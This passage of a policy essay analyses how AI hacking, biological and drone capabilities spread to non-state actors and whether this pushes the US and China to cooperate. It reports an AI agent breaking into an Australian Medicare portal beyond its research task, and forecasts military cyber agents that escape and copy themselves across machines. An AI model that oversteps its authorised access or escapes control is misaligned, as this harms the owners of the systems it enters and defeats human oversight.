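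Dubber and Lazar use the leak to show how quickly advanced tools reach criminals and extremists. However, the American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia, so in the two most famous cases it was other states that used the leaked tools. Microsoft had also released a fix two months before WannaCry, and organisations that had not installed it suffered the worst damage. A leaked AI model would be harder to deal with, because once one flaw was fixed, the model could be used to look for another.

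Hacking is the capability most likely to spread this way because nearly all of it is software. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) notes that companies increasingly sell intrusion tools on the open market after developing them for governments or businesses. Biological advice and drone software can spread the same way, but their users still need a laboratory or drones.

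The faster AI hacking capabilities spread, the less a state gains from having them first. A government that expects its rivals, and then criminals, to have a comparable model within a year gains little from a brief monopoly and a good deal from repairing its own networks. It also has more reason to report flaws to software makers instead of saving them for its spies, because someone else's AI may find them too. But governments have been slow to control the spread. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly does not cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

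Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. The critic is probably right about hospitals, but a ban on open models would also have taken a useful tool from Hugging Face.

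### Proxies and the governments behind them

A state can also hand over a capability deliberately. The Chinese contractors who ran a scanning platform from 2018 to 2026 belonged to a group that the FBI calls QTFY. According to Lee, its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Its last known operation, a scan of an American election system in June 2026, failed. A joint advisory, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), warned other possible victims. (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a unit of the American military.)

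Contractors gave Beijing extra staff but limited deniability, because American investigators identified both their employer and its clients. Criminals and armed groups are easier to disown but harder to control, because they have their own aims and may resell a tool or use it on a target the sponsor wanted to leave alone. For this reason, Dubber and Lazar warn governments against giving autonomous hacking systems to proxies.

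The sabotage model shows when using a proxy might still be worth the risk. Suppose retaliation would do a state 60 units of harm, and the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the state's own hackers. The expected harm is 30 units. If a proxy cuts the chance of identification to 20 per cent, the expected harm falls to 12. A 10 per cent chance that the proxy exceeds its orders, doing the state 100 units of harm, raises the total to 22, which is still less than the 30 expected if the state uses its own hackers.

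A state is therefore most likely to lend a proxy cyber tools for theft or minor disruption, where it can tolerate the proxy's mistakes. It would also want to be able to take the tools back. Giving the proxy access to a tool that runs on the state's own servers is safer than giving it a copy of the software, because the state can watch what the proxy does and cut off access.

Biological weapons are much harder to lend safely. If misuse of a contagious disease would cause the sponsor a loss of 5,000, the same 10 per cent chance would add 500 to its expected loss. The disease could reach the sponsor's own population, and nobody could disable it remotely. The proxy could also threaten to release it there after a quarrel. A victim tracing the weapon would first suspect the few governments able to make it, and might retaliate against one of them with overwhelming force. No government is publicly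 known to have given a terrorist group a biological weapon.

AI could weaken one of these restraints by making it easier for a sponsor to deny involvement. A sophisticated biological attack has so far pointed to a state or a trained insider, but that inference would be weaker if a small group could plausibly have made the weapon with a chatbot's help. A contagious disease would still endanger the sponsor's own people. A poison or an organism that does not spread between people would be less dangerous to hand over, but a state that wants to kill one person can usually use its own operatives.

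Drones are easier for a sponsor to control because they have a limited range and the sponsor can stop supplying parts. Iran has supplied drones to armed groups in Lebanon and Yemen for years. Better guidance software would make such groups more useful to their sponsor without giving them the means to destroy that sponsor.

AI may also reduce governments' demand for hacking proxies. A government that hired contractors because it had too few hackers can use AI agents instead, and it can hide among criminals by running the same frameworks they use. Proxies would then appeal mainly to governments that want someone else to take the blame or that lack good hackers.

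Victims who cannot find the group that attacked them can put pressure on the government that shelters it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The threat of such retaliation gives a government a strong reason to police its territory, but only if it knows about the attackers and can stop them. Even a competent police force may see few signs of an attack planned by a few people with laptops and an open-weight model.

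The pressure would also fall more heavily on weak states. Western governments have long accused Russia of tolerating criminal hackers who leave Russian targets alone, but they have not used force against it, partly because it has nuclear weapons. Weak states lack that protection. In 1998, the United States destroyed a factory in Sudan, acting on suspicion. If AI made small groups more dangerous, powerful states would have more reason to launch such attacks on weak ones, and fear of non-state actors would lead to wars between states.

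### Attacks that point to the wrong country

A third party may want two powers to fight. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, describes a non-state group that attacks one country and disguises the attack as the work of another. AI makes it easier to plant false clues, especially in a foreign language.

The deception could start a war only under several conditions. The attack must do enough damage that leaders feel they have to respond. The false evidence must survive the first investigation, and the victim must retaliate before investigators find better evidence. Leaders must also find the accusation believable, which depends on what they already thought of the rival.

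Suppose leaders think that planted clues are four times as likely to appear if the rival is guilty as if somebody else is. In a calm period, they might start by putting the rival's guilt at 10 per cent, and the clues would raise that to about 31 per cent. In a crisis, they might start at 50 per cent, and the same clues would raise that to 80 per cent. A provocation that would fail in a calm period could therefore work in a crisis.

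Even then, the deception could easily fail, because a major power has spies and intercepted messages as well as traces on a server, and it knows that others may try to frame its rival. But a state can also be blamed by mistake when the attackers planned no deception. In 1998, American investigators mistook an intrusion by teenagers, who were not trying to start a war, for an Iraqi attack.

A group that tries to provoke a war with a biological attack faces an extra difficulty, because the victims may not realise that anyone has attacked them. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials first blamed careless food handling, and the truth came out only a year later, after the commune's leaders fell out. To start a war, a group would have to make an outbreak look like a particular government's deliberate attack, without revealing its own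 role.

Governments may be more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident as an attack. In 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, while President Trump said he had seen evidence that the virus came from a laboratory there. American intelligence agencies later concluded that nobody had developed it as a weapon. The accusations did not lead to war, but they made cooperation harder, and the two governments still disagree about the virus's origin. Leaders may be quicker to suspect an engineered disease if AI makes such diseases easier to imagine.

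Of the three capabilities, hacking lends itself most to deliberate provocation, because a cyber attack can come suddenly, look hostile at once and carry false clues. An outbreak unfolds over weeks, which leaves more time to investigate, though the investigation may never produce a clear answer. Drones fall between the two. A group could launch one near a disputed border and expect the victim to blame the state on the other side, but the wreckage would give investigators something to examine.

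The possibility of provocation gives governments a reason to retaliate more slowly and to keep a direct way to ask a rival whether it was responsible. A guilty government's claim that it was framed also becomes more believable as outsiders imitate states more often.

### AI agents that act without orders

An AI agent can break into a foreign government's computers without being told to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public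 health insurance system, and took public and non-public files.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later. |
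| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw. |
| 19 September | News of the incident reaches the prime minister's office. |
| 24 September | The government tells the public. |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*) and said it had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The criticism was fair, since OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after its staff had recorded it. But the government then took another nine days to tell Albanese. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

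Australia is an American ally, and nobody there had noticed the intrusion in time to blame anyone. The same break-in could have been dangerous in a hostile country. Suppose an American company's AI agent, asked to research missile defence, had broken into a Chinese military laboratory during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to American servers and seen that the intruder was looking for weapons data. They would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence, and the company might not have known for weeks that its agent was responsible.

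The Medicare case was one of several. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). In most cases that summer where models reached real systems during security tests, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An agent can therefore cause a diplomatic incident without exceptional skill.

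Hacking is again the capability most exposed to runaway agents, because an agent can cross a border through an ordinary internet connection, while a biological design program cannot carry an organism out of a laboratory by itself. States mainly become answerable for companies as well as for their own spies. A government that hosts AI developers now has a reason to demand quick reports of incidents, so that it can warn the victim before the victim decides who was responsible. A government that wants to hide a real operation can also blame it on a runaway agent.

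### A forecast of runaway military agents

Dubber and Lazar describe a much larger accident. They expect states to build military AI cyber agents that would plan and carry out attacks on power, water and fuel supplies without human help. Weaker countries might want one as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed their leadership. Competition would push governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly. An agent that escaped could copy itself across the world, with parts of the model running on many machines. Defenders who shut down some copies would have to keep looking for the rest.

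The June 2025 paper divides a cyber attack into seven stages and finds AI tools that can help with each one. Dubber and Lazar considered the tools weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides how to achieve its goal inside the network. That part of the forecast has held up well, since the agents in Taiwan and in the Vapor Panda campaign later carried out much of an intrusion. But separate abilities do not amount to a weapon that can survive on its own. Dubber and Lazar concede that delays and limited bandwidth would hamper a model spread over many distant machines, but they think a well-funded state could probably solve these engineering problems within a few years.

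Their answer to the objection that defenders would notice is less convincing. They list several thefts in which hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. Those cases show that a large model could be copied unnoticed, but to keep working it would also have to run on powerful chips, whose owners might notice the lost capacity or the electricity bill. WannaCry and NotPetya are also weak evidence because, although they spread quickly and did great damage, they did not have to run a large model on hacked computers.

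The dead hand can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works, but a government that demonstrated its agent would also give its enemies a chance to study it. Governments also have reason to hesitate before releasing something they cannot recall, because it could harm their own companies, as NotPetya harmed Russian ones.

The forecast gives no probability, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on preventing such an escape. Some of its recommended precautions, such as dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls for water and power, are worth taking anyway because they would also limit what a ransomware gang or a hostile state could do.

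## Whether shared fear of non-state actors brings rival states together

A criminal gang with a powerful hacking model could rob a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York, and a contagious disease could spread through both countries. The United States and China therefore have a reason to keep dangerous AI from such groups even while they compete. In 2026 this shared fear helped restart official talks between them. But neither government has publicly given up anything it wants for use against the other, and the history of cooperation against nuclear terrorism suggests that fear of terrorists rarely leads states to do so.

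### When a common danger favours cooperation

Rivals can cooperate most easily against a danger that threatens both about equally, provided the remedy weakens neither relative to the other. Stopping public chatbots from helping amateurs make biological weapons meets both conditions. An epidemic could reach both countries, and neither army gets weaker when a chatbot refuses to give such help. Hacking fits these conditions badly because, although criminals threaten both countries' banks, the best hacking models also help each government spy on the other. A government that gave up these models would lose that help and could not be sure that its rival had given them up too.

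Controls in only one country may also achieve little. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection on non-state actors, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers use whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Suppose American safeguards would stop 90 of every 100 would-be attackers. If all 90 can download an equally good Chinese model, the safeguards stop nobody. Each government's controls work better when the other has them too, so neither can leave the work to its rival. Attackers could also turn to a third country's model, and Zheng Lefeng, in the same collection, considers US–Chinese cooperation necessary but far from sufficient.

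### How large the shared danger has to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use a simple game to compare a common danger with the temptation to race. Two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

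- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- B is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the normal pace wins against one that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the harm that each country suffers if either of them accelerates.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but suffers c. If the gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate. If c is larger, both can hold back, and neither has a reason to accelerate alone.

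For example, if A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone brings a gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12, before subtracting the shared harm.

| What the countries do | If the shared harm is 5 | If the shared harm is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

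When the harm is 5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 65 each instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. When the harm is 20, each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, as in Root's game with shared dangers. A country gets 70 rather than 62 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 50 rather than 38 by accelerating if its rival accelerates.

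With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is greater than 12/c. If the shared harm, c, is 20, that chance must be above 60 per cent, and if the harm is 60, it must be above 20 per cent. A greater shared harm therefore lowers the confidence each country needs in the other, but they still need some. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want ways for each government to check what the other is doing.

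The model is weaker evidence about non-state actors than it may seem, because c combines misuse of AI with loss of control over it and conflict between great powers. If misuse accounted for only 5 of the 20, fear of non-state actors alone would not stop the race. In the model, the harm also arises only if somebody accelerates, but a terrorist could use an AI model that its developer built slowly and then released to everyone. Fear of terrorists is a better reason to control who gets finished AI models than to slow research.

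Both governments also have to see the danger the same way. If American leaders put the shared harm at 20 and Chinese leaders put it at 5, China will accelerate no matter what the United States does. American leaders who expect this will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences in perception.

In a second version of the game, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in every round. Suppose the shared harm is 5, so that accelerating alone is worth 7 more than holding back in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to earn each country about 0.8 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would for both to keep doing it. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 7 more per round. Cooperation is therefore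 harder to sustain when leaders believe AGI is close.

Michael Chase and William Marcellino (2025), in *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, also published by RAND, ask which of Mitre and Predd's five security problems give the United States and China reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. On the reasoning above, dangerous amateurs and uncontrollable machines should push the two countries together, because both would suffer. Wonder weapons and shifts in the balance of power should push them apart, because one country gains what the other loses. Instability does both, because neither government wants an accidental war, but each may want the other to fear one enough to back down.

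### Three summits in 2026

The talks began with a fear of non-state actors. In April, Claude Mythos had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. During the Beijing summit in May, Lawder reported that the US Treasury was helping the country's 11 largest banks fix flaws in their systems. The Treasury's work with the banks helps explain why Treasury Secretary Bessent, rather than a diplomat or a general, announced a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

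China's account was vaguer. Its foreign ministry said the presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not say what the dialogue would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. The two governments also signed nothing on AI guardrails in May, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The evidence for a protocol on non-state actors therefore came from American officials' statements.

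Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Roytburg reports that Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

The summit in Washington that week produced more in writing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's foreign ministry wrote that the countries could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. Both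 governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

"Misuse and abuse" could mean crimes by terrorists or what Beijing thinks the American government does with AI. The incident channel is also loosely defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

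A working channel would still help the two governments deal with runaway agents and planted clues. But a government can't pass on a warning until it has one, so companies would have to report incidents to governments faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to Australia.

Hours before the September talks, however, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

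Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi used the phrase more broadly than it is used in nuclear strategy, to describe a relationship that includes trade and the fight against drugs.

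The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, that agreement covers the two countries' armed forces and does nothing to keep AI from terrorists. It resembles the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that statement by saying that each government already wanted humans to control its own nuclear weapons, whatever the other promised. Such statements are easy to keep because they require little of either government. After three summits, the two governments had put a dialogue and a channel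 in writing but had published no limit on any AI model.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

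- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last aim directly concerns non-state actors, though quick reporting would also help with runaway agents. Burnham linked the proposal to a recent attack, apparently involving AI tools, on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

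Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. China might accept rules from Britain that it would reject from the United States, but Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing may not see much difference. The United States is the more immediate problem, because it has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham may get agreement on principles, but independent checks on American companies look unlikely while that remains American policy.

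### Resolution 1540 and nuclear terrorism

The closest precedent for an agreement against non-state actors is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. Two months earlier the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to guard dangerous materials, control exports and make it a crime for non-state actors to acquire these weapons or for anyone to help them do so.

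UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The United States, China and Russia could all vote for it because they all feared terrorists getting these weapons and did not have to give up any of their own. Agreement was harder where the proposal affected their rivalry. China distrusted American plans to stop suspicious ships at sea and had an explicit reference to interception removed from the draft. Enforcement has also been weak. Many governments were slow to pass the required laws, and the committee that follows their progress cannot punish them.

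The United States and Russia went further than passing laws. From 1991 the United States paid to secure or dismantle weapons and nuclear material that the Soviet Union had left behind, and in 2006 Presidents Bush and Putin launched a Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. At the end of 2014, months after seizing Crimea, Russia ended most of the joint work on securing its nuclear material. The Global Initiative stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Shared fear of nuclear terrorism had supported more than 20 years of useful work. The threat had not become less frightening, but the shared fear neither prevented the quarrel nor kept the cooperation going afterwards.

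The United States and China have also cooperated, on a smaller scale. In 2016 they opened a centre in Beijing to train people in nuclear security, and in 2017 they helped Ghana replace weapons-grade fuel in a research reactor that China had supplied. Both projects dealt with specific materials and revealed little about either country's arsenal.

According to Zheng, controls on nuclear terrorism succeeded because governments restricted scarce materials and took responsibility for companies and individuals on their territory, and because the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. A resolution on AI could create similar legal duties and perhaps a similar consensus, but it could not make models scarce, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because they still require materials and laboratories, although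 governments have not yet agreed on inspections for them.

### What cooperation would reveal

A government that shares a defence may also reveal a weakness. If American officials warn China that AI can break into a type of water pump, Chinese engineers can protect their pumps, but Chinese hackers also learn what to try on American ones. The warning may also close American spies' own route into Chinese systems. The same problem affects tests of AI models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the American government is developing a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to fear that publishing the thresholds would expose offensive and defensive operations.

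Arms control inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheat without learning so much that they endanger the country they inspect. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), explains why this makes some technologies much harder to control by treaty than others. The difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see little if the uses look different, and even close inspection reveals little else about the country if the technology has only a few specialised uses. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

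AI is close to that worst case. The same model may write a bank's software and search for flaws in a rival's radar, and an inspector who could tell which it was doing would probably learn a great deal about both. This is a strong reason not to expect a treaty that limits what governments do with AI in secret, but a weaker reason to doubt rules for public models, which outsiders can test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it needed no inspection in China because the Chinese company had released the model for anyone to download.

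The reaction to Mythos shows how rivalry can limit even defensive cooperation. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the original participants was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the American government restricted foreign access to the model and its safer version, Fable 5. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but as of July it still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. The United States had good reason to withhold a tool that Chinese spies could use, even though criminals who attack Chinese hospitals threaten everyone.

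### Whose rules

Controls against terrorists can also preserve the leading country's advantage. In May Bessent said the United States would not be discussing AI with China if China were ahead. He also spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spreading them worldwide. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks were partly a way to keep the American lead. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

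Open-weight models are the easiest way for non-state actors to get AI that no company can monitor, so a serious agreement against misuse would have to deal with them. But Chinese companies release most of their models with open weights, so a ban would hurt them more than it would hurt the American companies that keep their best models closed.

Suppose a common rule that prevents misuse would be worth 10 each to the United States and China, but China would also lose 15 in business and influence. China would refuse, because it would be 5 worse off. The two countries together would still gain 5, so the United States could make the deal worthwhile for both by giving China something worth between 5 and 10, such as access to better chips.

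MacCarthy and Schonander oppose that kind of bargain. They want experts from both countries to share methods and then act in parallel, without making one side's safety measures depend on the other's concessions. They would leave chip exports, China's policy on open models and access to American models off the agenda. This would make the talks much easier to hold and keep the safeguards from collapsing whenever a trade dispute arose. But excluding China's policy on open models would leave one of the main ways dangerous models reach the public unaddressed. They do recommend sharing methods for making open models safer, but this would help only if those methods still worked after users modified the models.

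Chinese specialists mostly want cooperation too, but with China as an equal. The newsletter that described China's account of the May summit collected several of their views, which are not official policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept frameworks defined by the United States alone. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

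Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects, such as joint exercises and a common vocabulary for AI risks. Xiao worries about attacks by non-state actors and about the chance that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would start from the 2024 nuclear statement, work out how to apply it in practice, and invite Britain, France and Russia to join.

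American opinion is also divided. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May, the Republican James Lankford supported them and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected the talks to involve intellectual property theft.

### Where cooperation could start

Chan proposes that the two governments adopt common safeguards for public models, share information about people who have tried to misuse them, and set up a crisis hotline. The hotline requires the least trust, because a government can answer a call without disclosing how its AI works. Common safeguards require somewhat more, but each country can check them by testing the other's public models. Sharing information about suspects is the hardest, because it could reveal how a government watches its citizens or a company watches its customers,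 and because the two governments may disagree about who is a terrorist and who is a dissident.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges between the US and China. China's own AI safety framework lists these dangers, and neither government wants the knowledge behind them to spread. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, under top-secret conditions, and helped the company develop filters that detect dangerous questions. Other companies are learning the method through an industry group. Sharing it with China would be more delicate, because a detailed list of what to block would also show which information is most useful for building a weapon.

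Hacking is a worse place to begin cooperating, even though it led the United States and China to start talking. Americans suspect China of breaking into their infrastructure and copying their AI models, and the National Security Agency both defends American networks and attacks foreign ones. The two governments might still cooperate against bank theft, because neither gains much by protecting the criminals. They are unlikely to tell each other about flaws in power grids or military networks that they may want to exploit in a war.

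Governments that sincerely fear the same terrorists can still waste a meeting if the wrong people attend. Asia Society points out that in both the United States and China, the people who understand how to test advanced models are often not the officials with the authority to make decisions. When the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

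Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He suggests that China and Taiwan find a way to coexist that both can accept. In his view, the rivalry has to ease before cooperation against terrorists can fully succeed. The nuclear record partly contradicts this. Washington and Moscow secured much dangerous material without settling their disputes, although they stopped most of that work when the disputes became severe.
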